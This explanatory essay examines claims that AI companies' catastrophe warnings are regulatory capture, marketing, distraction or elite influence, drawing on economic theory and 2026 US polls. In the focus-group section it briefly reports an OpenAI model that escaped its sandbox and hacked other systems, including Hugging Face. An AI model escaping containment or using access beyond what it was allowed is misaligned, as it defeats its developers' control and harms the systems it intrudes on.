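# Why AI safety warnings are suspected of serving the powerful, and what answers the suspicion

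## What exactly are AI safety warnings suspected of?

AI safety warnings are public statements that artificial intelligence may cause very great harm, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon or by escaping its developers' control. The most serious warnings are about existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, have talked about such dangers for years. In late 2026 their leaders asked governments, more urgently than before, to limit their own industry.

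On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the US government should have authority to block the training or release of a model. The same day OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, called in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, answered that Amodei's plan was obvious "regulatory capture", as VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. Regulatory capture means bending public rules to serve the regulated industry, or some firms in it, over the public. Amodei had written in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that Anthropic's advocacy had already drawn accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory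 capture.

Those are different accusations, and they don't all apply to the same people.

### Who gives the warnings

Company heads sell products, compete with rivals and help draft rules, so nearly every version of the charge can apply to them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei called for a slowdown while Anthropic was ahead of its commercial rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public. Current employees often own shares too.

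Academics are harder to accuse of self-interest because they usually have no product to sell. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, both warn that AI could be catastrophic, and Hinton left Google in 2023 before taking up the cause full-time. Critics of academics usually point instead to fame, grants, or a willingness to lend their reputation to someone else's business plan. Nonprofits depend on donations, so their critics tend to focus on who the donors are. Government institutes that test AI systems, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, have no market share to protect, but they do have budgets and rely on companies for access to models. Evidence that a company head profits from a warning therefore doesn't show that Bengio has a similar motive.

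### The four claims

The *capture claim* is that AI companies warn of danger to obtain rules that only large firms can afford to follow. Sacks's remark is a pure example. If the claim is true, we would expect the companies to press for rules with high fixed costs, resist exemptions for small developers, and lose enthusiasm for any rule that would hurt them more than their rivals.

The *marketing claim* is that companies call their AI dangerous to make it look powerful and worth buying or investing in. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) rejects this claim but fairly describes its logic, which is that a machine clever enough to wipe out humanity can surely handle office work. If the claim is true, warnings should cluster around product launches and fundraising, and should stop once they start to reduce sales.

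According to the *distraction claim*, talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from harms AI does now. Alexander gives the example of a newspaper, where every inch about extinction is unavailable for stories about plagiarism or water use. If the claim is right, attention to present harms should shrink as attention to catastrophe grows. Nobody has to intend this effect, so even an honest professor could cause it.

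The *elite network claim* is that a small, wealthy and well-connected group uses AI risk to gain control over policy. The suspects are donors, the organisations they fund and the officials who come from those organisations, at least as much as the AI companies. If the claim is true, the money and appointments behind the warnings should trace back to a few sources, and people outside the group with equal expertise should be much less worried.

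Critics often hold several of these suspicions at once, but the marketing and capture claims are harder to combine than they seem. A company that only wants to look powerful needs publicity and has good reason to fight an actual law, while a company that wants to shut out rivals needs the law to pass. So if a firm warns of catastrophe and then lobbies against a strict safety bill, its conduct supports the marketing claim and counts against the capture claim, at least as Sacks stated it.

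### Where the idea of capture comes from

The capture claim gets much of its force from economics. In 1971 George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry", which then has it designed and run mostly for its own benefit. (He never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in their chapter on it.) Stigler started from the state's power to compel people, which no firm has. An industry might use that power to get cash, keep out new rivals, hold back substitute products or fix prices.

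Stigler argued that an industry can usually get something better from government than cash, because newcomers arrive to share a subsidy. His example was the quota on oil imports, which cost American consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. A cash subsidy of $2.5 billion would have suited the industry equally well, but the existing refiners would have had to split it with every new refiner it attracted. Control over entry avoids this problem. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed US airlines, had not let any new trunk airline start since its creation in 1938. In trucking, more than 5,000 applications for new certificates came in each year while the number of licensed carriers fell.

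Stigler also tried to show the mechanism statistically. In the early 1930s every US state limited the weight of trucks, which were taking freight from the railways. He expected looser limits where many farmers owned trucks, where railways mainly carried goods over long distances (so trucks threatened them less), and where roads were good. The limits followed this pattern, and the three factors together accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana protected railways more openly. They allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on a truck serving one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds on a truck serving two or more, which could compete with the train.

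Stigler drew partly on the economist Mancur Olson to explain why voters put up with this, according to ProMarket (2021), an economics site at the University of Chicago. On this account, a small group of producers can organise to lobby and fund campaigns, while millions of consumers with a few dollars each at stake mostly can't.

The 1971 paper is awkward to apply to AI because Stigler found that politics tends to give small firms *more* weight than the market does. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 percent of their daily input, and the largest only 3.8 percent. The losers in his theory are consumers, makers of rival products and firms that haven't entered the industry yet. The capture claim about AI is that a few giants beat the small firms in their own industry. That is possible, but it requires an extra argument about who controls the lobbying.

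Later economists softened the thesis. A critical reappraisal on ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the thesis's five core weaknesses, with the famous line about acquired regulation as the main example. Sam Peltzman accepted the thesis's insight, but not as an absolute rule (summarised in Conversable Economist, 2022). A rule can protect the public and also favour incumbents, the large firms already established in a market. For example, the US requirement that drug makers prove new medicines safe and effective may well be good for patients, but an established firm can meet it far more easily than a small one.

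### Bootleggers and Baptists

Stigler's account leaves out the people who want a rule for its own sake. Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, added them in a 1983 article. In the 1970s he had reviewed proposed federal regulations, expecting to teach regulators some economics, but found that many already knew it. More surprisingly, industry representatives did not always oppose the costly rules, and some feared he would succeed in getting rid of them.

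Yandle's explanation in *Bootleggers and Baptists* is named for two groups that supported the laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists thought it wrong to drink on the Sabbath. Bootleggers sold untaxed moonshine, and the laws removed their legal competition for one day a week. Lee, in *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters*, adds that the bootleggers' financial interest might never have gotten the ban through a legislature without the moral case, which the Baptists made for free. The two groups did not have to conspire or even speak to each other.

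In the AI version, the academics and nonprofits who fear catastrophe are the Baptists and the companies are the bootleggers. The comparison is useful, but people tend to infer too much from it. Yandle's Baptists are sincere, and the bootlegger's profits are not evidence for or against the claim that Sunday drinking does harm. The fit is also imperfect, because bootleggers did not preach. Amodei's critics find him so suspect because he seems to play both parts.

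### A stricter test

By the 2000s cries of capture were everywhere, and two Harvard scholars thought most of them badly supported. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, objected above all to the habit of inferring a rule's purpose from its winners. Any regulation moves money around, so anyone who looks for a winner will find one. They defined capture as the consistent or repeated turning of regulation away from the public interest and toward the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". On their standard, a person who alleges capture should do three things:

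- give an account of the public interest that is definite enough for others to prove it wrong
- show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's
- show that the industry intended the move, and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it

Motive alone doesn't prove the last of these. Carpenter and Moss quote the novelist P. D. James: "Every death was a suspicious death if one looked only at motive." Their standard is hard to meet even in textbook cases. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railway president, advising him to keep the new Interstate Commerce Commission because it would eventually come round to the railways' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but it proves only that one lawyer made a prediction. The Civil Aeronautics Board, Stigler's own example, comes closest to meeting the standard in the United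 States, but even there Carpenter and Moss find proof of industry intent and action elusive. They concede that such a strict standard will miss some real capture, but think false alarms are the bigger problem.

The capture claim about AI is hard to prove by this standard. An account of the public interest has to include a view of how dangerous AI is. A licensing system that keeps out small developers harms the public if the danger is slight, but might be justified if the danger is grave. So a critic cannot establish capture in this sense without taking a position on whether the warnings are true. A shift in policy is also hard to find so far. VandeHei and Allen counted no new laws in the eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay, so at the federal level critics can allege only attempted capture.

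Carpenter and Moss add two distinctions that matter for AI. The first is between weak capture, where the public still does better with the captured rule than with none, and strong capture, where the public would be better off if the rule were scrapped or replaced. The second is between the capture Stigler described and *corrosive* capture, which runs in the opposite direction. In corrosive capture, firms get rules weakened, or get a lenient national rule that overrides stricter local ones. Carpenter and Moss think most of the alarm of recent decades has been about this kind.

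Some accusations against AI companies look more like the corrosive kind. Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, calls a bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress "remarkably self-serving". As Politico described the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Sacks fears rules so burdensome that only the largest companies can comply. A threshold this high raises the opposite worry, that the rules would hardly constrain those companies, so Merchant and Sacks would want opposite amendments even if both called the problem "capture".

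Academic writers on AI use the word "capture" more loosely than Carpenter and Moss do. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, treat industry participation as an important part of policymaking that can also lead to capture. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, assume that capture of AI regulation is already pervasive and set out to map its mechanisms.

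### Motive and truth

Whether a warning is self-serving and whether it is true are separate questions. A locksmith who wants to sell locks may be right that there are burglars about, and a Baptist who sincerely believes that Sunday drinking ruins families may be wrong.

The motive behind a warning is irrelevant only to people who can check the evidence themselves. Also on 30 November, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. Cryptographers could examine that result themselves, whatever Anthropic's reasons for publishing it. They judged that the attack needed impractical amounts of computing power, but were alarmed enough to form an emergency review group.

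Most people can't check a claim that some future system will escape human control, so they have to decide how much to trust the person making it, and that person's motive matters a good deal. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a system is dangerous, and then an insider warns that it is. If the insider would give that warning 90 percent of the time about a dangerous system and 10 percent of the time about a safe one, the listener should now put the chance at 50 percent. But if the insider profits from alarm, and would give the warning 80 percent of the time about a safe system too, the listener's estimate should rise only to about 11 percent.

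A warning from the second insider is almost no evidence of danger. Cynics about AI companies tend to go too far and treat it as evidence of safety. "They would say that anyway" is a reason to set the warning aside and look at other evidence, but it doesn't make the danger any less likely. A sincere warning can be just as uninformative. Someone who would come to believe in catastrophe whatever the facts were will warn about safe systems as readily as about dangerous ones, so their warning is no better evidence than the profiteer's.

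Motive also matters to a listener who is already convinced of the danger, because somebody has to write the rules and decide when a developer has broken them. Two writers raise objections that would apply even if Amodei were honest and right. Karpf is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but still objects to letting the industry police itself. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks President Trump is a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to do the regulating.

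## How many people share the suspicion?

Most Americans distrust the people who run AI companies, but far fewer think those people's warnings are fake. In 2026 polls, between 26 and 78 percent voiced some version of the suspicion, depending on the question. The range is wide because three attitudes are easily confused: distrust of AI leaders in general, doubt about the rules AI companies propose, and disbelief in the warnings about danger. Many people who distrust the leaders still believe in the danger.

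### Disbelief in the warnings

Public First, a London polling firm, came closest to asking whether the warnings are self-serving when it surveyed 2,064 US adults online for Politico on 13–15 September 2026 (margin of error 2.2 points). About half said that AI leaders who warn the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Another 26 percent said the warnings were marketing meant to make the leaders' products look more powerful or important. Roughly a quarter must have given another answer or none.

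The marketing claim is a minority view, though 26 percent of American adults is around 70 million people. The timing may have lowered that figure. Amodei had published his call for a slowdown only days earlier, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had endorsed it. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) recounts that an Anthropic researcher had also just quit, accusing the company of "gambling with our lives".

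More than 26 percent of respondents may hold some form of the suspicion. They had to weigh sincerity against marketing, and a person who thinks Amodei is both truly frightened and keen on a law that hurts his rivals would probably have picked "genuinely believe". Respondents could also pick that answer without thinking the warnings are right. Public First offered no answer that matched the capture, distraction or elite network claims.

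### Doubts about the rules

The best figure for the capture claim comes from a question about proposed rules, with no mention of warnings. Verasight, an American survey firm, put it to 1,690 US adults on 18–19 June 2026, with a margin of error of 2.8 points. Respondents read that AI companies had proposed regulations for the AI industry, and then chose the view closest to their own. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) gives these results:

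- 43 percent said the proposals are "primarily designed to benefit the companies"
- 9 percent said they are primarily designed to protect the public
- 15 percent said public interest and company self-interest motivate them equally
- 33 percent were unsure or said they didn't have enough information

Among the two-thirds who had an opinion, about 64 percent thought the proposals mainly serve the companies and 14 percent thought they mainly serve the public. This result is harder to interpret than it looks, because the first answer also included the explanation that the companies benefit "by shaping regulations in ways that favor established players and block competition". That is nearly the same as the capture claim, and the answer combined it with the looser idea that the companies are looking after themselves. A respondent who thought the proposals were self-serving because they were too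 *weak*, as Merchant thinks of Anthropic's bill, had no better answer to choose.

The 43 percent figure therefore probably overstates how many people think the companies want to shut out rivals. More than 43 percent may see self-interest of some kind, since adding the 15 percent who saw equal motives brings the total to 58 percent.

Few respondents can have had a particular proposal in mind, either. Only 51 percent had heard of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and Verasight asked the question without describing any of the proposals. Many respondents probably reacted to the words "AI companies".

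### Distrust of the people in charge

People do react badly to those words. CBS News (2026) and YouGov asked 2,064 US adults on 13–15 May whether AI companies and developers are trying to encourage AI's use for each of four purposes. Seventy-eight percent said yes to "give themselves more power", and the same share to replacing human workers. But 71 percent said yes to scientific and medical advances, and 68 percent to making tasks easier.

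Critics could easily misuse the 78 percent figure. CBS News asked why companies *promote* AI, and warning of catastrophe is close to the opposite of promoting it. Respondents could also say yes to all four purposes. Since 78 percent said companies want more power and 71 percent said they want to advance science or medicine, at least 49 percent must have said both.

The results are bleaker when polls ask about trust. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 45 percent of Americans said they had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29 percent answered "not so much", and only 3 percent had a lot of trust.

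A survey that Anthropic paid for found a similar result. YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over for the company in November and December 2025. Only 15 percent trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution on the list (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic had little reason to exaggerate public distrust of companies like itself, although it used the same announcement to promote its policy proposals. The large sample reduces the random error to 0.6 points, but it can't correct for any differences between people who join online panels and everyone else.

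Young adults expressed little trust in AI executives in an August 2026 survey for the broadcaster CNBC, reported by Wilkins (2026) in *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately*. The survey asked more than 1,000 people aged 18 to 34 which of nine executives they trust to act responsibly on AI. Alex Karp, the head of the data company Palantir, did worst, with 81 percent choosing "don't trust". Microsoft's Satya Nadella did best, but only 35 percent trusted him. Musk and Altman have both warned of catastrophe, and 70 percent distrusted Musk and 69 percent distrusted Altman. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, who is much less associated with such warnings, was distrusted by 71 percent. The warnings do not seem to have raised or lowered young people's trust in Musk and Altman by much.

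All of these questions are broad, and the broadest may be YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), a daily poll question from 13 November about the leaders of major AI companies. A person answering it might be thinking of layoffs, stolen artwork, electricity bills or a chatbot that gave their child bad advice. Even a very low rating would not show whether people believe what the leaders say about extinction.

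When Verasight asked Americans whether various kinds of company do more good or more harm, they rated AI companies roughly the same as oil and gas companies and much better than tobacco companies. The share who said companies do more harm than good was 37 percent for AI, 31 percent for drugs, 40 percent for oil and gas, 51 percent for social media, 60 percent for casinos and 75 percent for tobacco.

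### Distrust and fear in the same people

Distrust of AI leaders does not seem to make the American public dismiss the danger. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent were very concerned (38 percent) or somewhat concerned (35 percent) that future AI systems could threaten human survival, almost the same share as the 74 percent with little or no trust in AI leaders.

Quinnipiac's release does not say how many people gave both answers, but simple arithmetic sets a minimum. Out of every 100 respondents, 27 did not express concern and 26 did not express distrust. Suppose that these were entirely different people, which is the arrangement that makes the overlap as small as possible. They would add up to 53, and the remaining 47 would have to be both concerned and distrustful. In general, if shares *a* and *b* of a group hold two views, at least *a* + *b* − 100 percent hold both:

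73 + 74 − 100 = 47 percent

The true figure could be anything from 47 to 73 percent. If the two attitudes were unrelated, it would be about 54 percent. Quinnipiac polled 1,202 people, according to *ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığın varlığını tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor* from Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı, so sampling error could put each poll percentage off by about three points. If both were three points too high, the minimum would fall to 41 percent. Even then, most people who distrust AI leaders would also be worried about human survival.

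The same method works on Verasight's survey, and the result bears more directly on the capture claim. In that survey, 85 percent of respondents were very or somewhat concerned about AI systems acting in ways that humans can no longer control or shut down, and 43 percent thought the companies' proposals were mainly self-serving. At least 28 percent must therefore have held both views, so at least about two-thirds of the people who suspected the proposals were also worried about losing control of AI.

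This only works for the milder answers. Only 38 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents were *very* concerned and 45 percent had *no* trust at all, which adds up to less than 100, so in principle nobody need have held both views in their strong form. And "somewhat concerned" is a cheap thing to tell a pollster. How many Americans count as worried depends heavily on the wording:

- 73 percent were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival (Quinnipiac, September)
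- 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, and 37 percent called the risk significant or almost certain (Public First, September)
- 27 percent of registered voters thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (The Argument, an American magazine, May–June)

Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes the magazine's poll of 3,008 voters. Only 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two, which is a reason to be cautious about how deeply people hold these beliefs.

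The fear predates this year's warnings. In July 2023 YouGov polled 1,001 Americans for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that three in four Democrats and Republicans alike believed AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. The questions were worded differently, so the 2023 and 2026 figures don't establish a trend.

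People can fear AI and distrust those who build it without contradiction. Distrust may even be one reason for the fear, since a dangerous machine is more frightening in the hands of someone you think reckless or greedy. Quinnipiac's respondents were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity (52 percent) than about AI agents doing harm on their own (33 percent). It would therefore be a mistake to assume that Amodei or Altman persuaded all 73 percent. They may have got their fears from films, news of accidents, or their opinion of Altman.

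Some focus groups suggest that warnings from AI leaders do little to persuade part of the public. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, describes two rounds of sessions the firm ran in July and August, in which conservatives and liberals reacted to messages about AI risk. The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei do. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced that argument with the story of an OpenAI model that escaped its sandbox (a closed test environment) and hacked others, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. The risk now seemed real to them, after sounding like conjecture in July.

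Engagious reported no percentages, and it also changed other parts of the script, for instance by admitting that AI risk sounds like science fiction. So the sessions can't show how much the speakers mattered. Controlled experiments on self-interested speakers can answer that question better. But the sessions do suggest that at least some people who dismiss an executive's warning would accept the danger on other evidence.

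### Party and age

Suspicion of AI companies is more bipartisan than most political opinions in the United States. The parties differ more over whether AI is moving too fast and whether government has done enough. The clearest evidence of this comes from two surveys that used probability-based panels, whose members are recruited at random. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 1,320 adults surveyed in June and July. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports the AP-NORC research centre's interviews with 2,140 adults in late September. The party figures on disclosure, review and blocking come from Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026).

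| View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI companies promote AI to give themselves more power | 83% | 75% | 8 | CBS News |
| Companies must publish safety-test results | 90% | 88% | 2 | Verasight |
| Outsiders must review the most powerful systems before release | 91% | 87% | 4 | Verasight |
| The federal government may block a system found to pose a risk | 83% | 80% | 3 | Verasight |
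| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 70% (Harris voters) | 60% (Trump voters) | 10 | The Express Tribune |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | 22 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 | Labow |

Republicans seem especially wary of Anthropic. In June, when the company was publicly disputing a new model's safety with the Trump administration, Verasight asked people whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to determine if the model was safe. Among Republicans, 38 percent chose the government and 9 percent chose Anthropic. Among all adults, the figures were 30 and 14 percent, and 56 percent said they didn't know enough to judge. Party loyalty may explain some of the Republicans' answers, since the administration was Republican.

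The differences by age are less clear. In Verasight's survey, 53 percent of adults under 30 thought the companies' proposals were mainly self-serving, against 39 percent of those aged 65 and over. Much of this gap arises because more older people were unsure, and among those with an opinion the figures are about 71 and 64 percent. The CBS News poll found the opposite pattern, where 71 percent of under-30s and 79 percent of the oldest group said that companies want more power for themselves. So there is no good basis for calling the suspicion a young person's view, although Gallup (2026) found that young adults had lost enthusiasm for AI more sharply than others this year.

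One age pattern is slight evidence against the idea that suspicion and fear are compatible. The under-30s were the most suspicious of the companies' proposals and the least likely to be *very* concerned about losing control of AI (34 percent, against 56 percent of the oldest group). Suspicion may reduce people's fear. But younger and older people differ in many other ways, and the young were about as likely as the old to be not concerned at all (15 and 14 percent).

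### Whom people would rather rely on

Most Americans who doubt the companies' motives don't reject safety rules. In Verasight's survey, 89 percent supported making companies disclose the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems, and the same share supported review by independent evaluators before deployment. Eighty-one percent would let the federal government block a system it found to pose a risk.

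These are very close to what Anthropic, one of the suspected companies, had by then proposed: mandatory independent testing, transparency requirements and government power to block or recall dangerous systems. At least 32 percent of respondents (43 + 89 − 100) both thought company proposals mainly self-serving and supported independent review, so roughly three-quarters or more of the suspicious respondents supported it. People can consistently want a rule and doubt the company that offers to write it, because they might expect the details to favour the company much more than the headline suggests.

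Support this high usually depends partly on how the question is worded. Verasight's published answers include no "unsure" option, and respondents didn't have to consider a drawback. Quinnipiac's poll is better evidence because it asked about independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 86 percent still said yes, with 9 percent opposed. Independent oversight stands out less when people have to set priorities. In Anthropic's survey, where respondents picked their top three ways to make AI serve humanity, 29 percent chose independent watchdogs with real power, compared with 47 percent for legal liability for harm and 44 percent for putting safety ahead of growth.

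The focus groups gave similar results on motives and rules. Participants supported all six policies Engagious tested, whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. People can want outside checks on AI companies without believing the warnings or the people who give them.

It is less clear whom they would accept as the checker. When the government and AI companies disagree about safety, 49 percent of Verasight's respondents would generally give the government the final say and 15 percent the companies. Yet in a CBS News poll, 67 percent said government policy probably or certainly will not ensure that AI is used appropriately, and in an AP-NORC poll, 39 percent said neither party can be trusted to handle AI well. One liberal woman in the Engagious sessions asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" In Anthropic's survey, 20 percent trusted the federal government to make decisions about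 AI, five points more than trusted the companies, and 43 percent trusted independent experts.

### Outside the United States

All the figures above are American, and the evidence from elsewhere is thinner and less direct. Most Britons have negative opinions of AI firms, according to YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*, but tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular. Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, puts the share who aren't fans of the AI giants at three in five. In the American ranking, too, AI companies are disliked but much less than tobacco companies. These British polls measure opinions of the companies, though, and people can dislike a firm without believing that its safety warnings are a ploy.

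The widest international figure comes from a survey of 17 major countries that the accounting firm KPMG published in February 2023. As Axios noted, 71 percent of people in it thought AI regulation necessary. The wish for rules therefore extends well beyond the United States, but people can want rules without having any view about why a company would ask for them. The estimates of how many people suspect the companies' proposals or warnings, 43 and 26 percent, apply to American adults in the summer and autumn of 2026 and don't represent world opinion.

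## Who makes the accusation, and how did it spread?

The accusation took its present form in 2023, when AI ethics researchers, technology investors and defenders of freely downloadable models each made a version of it within about seven months. By September 2026 the US president was also making a version of it. These accusers want very different things from government, and some contradict each other about what the AI companies would gain.

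### The accusers of 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Bengio and Musk both signed it, and Musk had incorporated an AI company of his own about two weeks earlier. On 16 May Altman told a Senate committee that government should license the most powerful models. Two weeks after that, the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all signed. The head of a leading company had therefore asked for licences and warned of extinction within two weeks, which was almost enough on its own to prompt the capture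 claim.

The first objection came from the left, and it was mainly the distraction claim. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell had written a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of language models, which the pause letter cited in its own support. On 31 March they replied that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed the letter's sensible suggestions. They were concerned about harms that were already happening: exploited workers, mass data theft, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They argued that companies cause these harms, and that talk of powerful digital minds makes the machine look responsible instead. They asked for *more* regulation, starting with a duty to disclose what data a model was trained on.

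Émile Torres, a philosopher and former supporter of the movement Torres now attacks, criticized the ideas behind the warnings. With Gebru, Torres argued that the people racing to build superintelligence and the people who fear it belong to one family of futurist movements, including transhumanism and effective altruism. Effective altruism tries to work out how to do the most good and often ranks AI risk near the top of its priorities. Their argument is an early form of the elite network claim, though it rests more on a shared ideology than on money. The AI Now Institute, a New York research group, focused more on market power. In an April 2023 report, it argued that large AI models depend on data, computing power and market reach that only a few firms have. It wanted companies to have to prove they were doing no harm, and it worried that relying on audits would entrench the industry further.

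In *Why AI Will Save the World*, published on 6 June 2023, Marc Andreessen, one of Silicon Valley's best-known investors, borrowed Bruce Yandle's distinction between Baptists, who sincerely believe a regulation is needed, and bootleggers, who profit from it. His bootleggers were company heads who would make more money if regulation created a cartel of government-approved AI vendors, protected from startups and open models. He thought the bootleggers usually win. His example was banking, where the reforms after the 2008 crisis were meant to deal with banks that were too big to fail, but the biggest banks got bigger. He argued separately that the Baptists were wrong about the danger, because software has not evolved to want anything and so has no motive to kill us.

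The third group cared most about open models, which anyone can download, modify and run. Licensing threatens these models because a developer can't supervise copies it no longer controls. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's AI research team Google Brain, told the *Australian Financial Review* in October 2023 that some large technology companies were creating fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open source. The same month Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting regulatory capture. He told the academics on their side that their "fear-mongering campaigns" would end with a small number of companies controlling AI, which he considered the real catastrophe.

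LeCun had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, so the three laureates now disagreed in public about both the danger and the motives. Hinton replied to Ng that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat, which did not fit the theory of a big-tech conspiracy. That is a fair defense of Hinton, but it doesn't answer the suspicion about Altman.

### The White House joins in

In October 2025 the charge came for the first time from an official with influence over the rules. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, had published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, based on a talk at a conference in Berkeley. He called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", and argued that people could learn to live with it only by admitting what it was and mastering their fear. His practical requests were mild. 404 Media's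 *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*, which is scathing about the essay's "tortured analogies", summarizes the requests as asking companies to be open about what they are building and to listen to people's concerns.

Sacks was then the White House's "AI and crypto czar". On 14 October he replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and blamed it for what he called a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

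The frenzy referred mostly to California. Anthropic had opposed a proposed ten-year federal ban on state AI regulation and backed California's SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety protocols. It was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. After the bill passed, OpenAI said it could "live with it".

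Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas and would have preferred a single federal standard, but that Congress was slow. A week later Amodei published a long statement. Its main defence, as 404 Media noted, was that Anthropic had backed SB 53 only once the bill exempted all but the biggest developers. That is a decent answer to the charge that this law was meant to crush startups, but a weaker one to the complaint about a frenzy, since one state's law may encourage others with less generous exemptions.

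By then the argument was as much about party politics as about economics. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and a large Democratic donor, called Anthropic "one of the good guys". Sacks answered by attacking Hoffman's politics, and Musk added "Indeed." Sacks then said the "real issue" was Anthropic's agenda to "backdoor Woke AI" through Democratic states. This was very different from the complaint Gebru and her co-authors had made, although both they and Sacks had used the word "fearmongering".

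### August and September 2026

The quarrel resumed in August 2026 on the *All In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts. The investor Gavin Baker said that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic's spokeswoman called this "complete and utter nonsense". *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) describes the argument that followed. Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller competitors. Sacks replied that AI was "too powerful to centralize" and that any AI agency would become a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American office that issues driving licences and is famous for its queues.

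That last phrase is far from Andreessen's position in 2023. Sacks was now arguing that AI is too powerful for anyone to have exclusive control of it, which concedes that the warnings are partly right.

Baker also complained that Amodei's gloomy statements were turning the public against AI and making business harder for the whole industry. If Baker is right, the warnings are bad marketing, at least for AI companies in general. Amodei denied being the main cause of the public's mood, which he blamed on "a crisis of trust". He said the fairest criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered on their big promises.

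Three weeks later the warnings got much louder. In the second week of September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that the people building AI sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before 2030. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work there, agreed and put the chance of that happening within ten years above 10 percent. On Saturday 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Altman wrote within hours, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and promised to give independent evaluators the same access to OpenAI that Amodei had offered at Anthropic. Reece (2026), who prefers OpenAI's products, remarked in a personal blog post, *Pacing the frontier*, that the two men don't agree on much.

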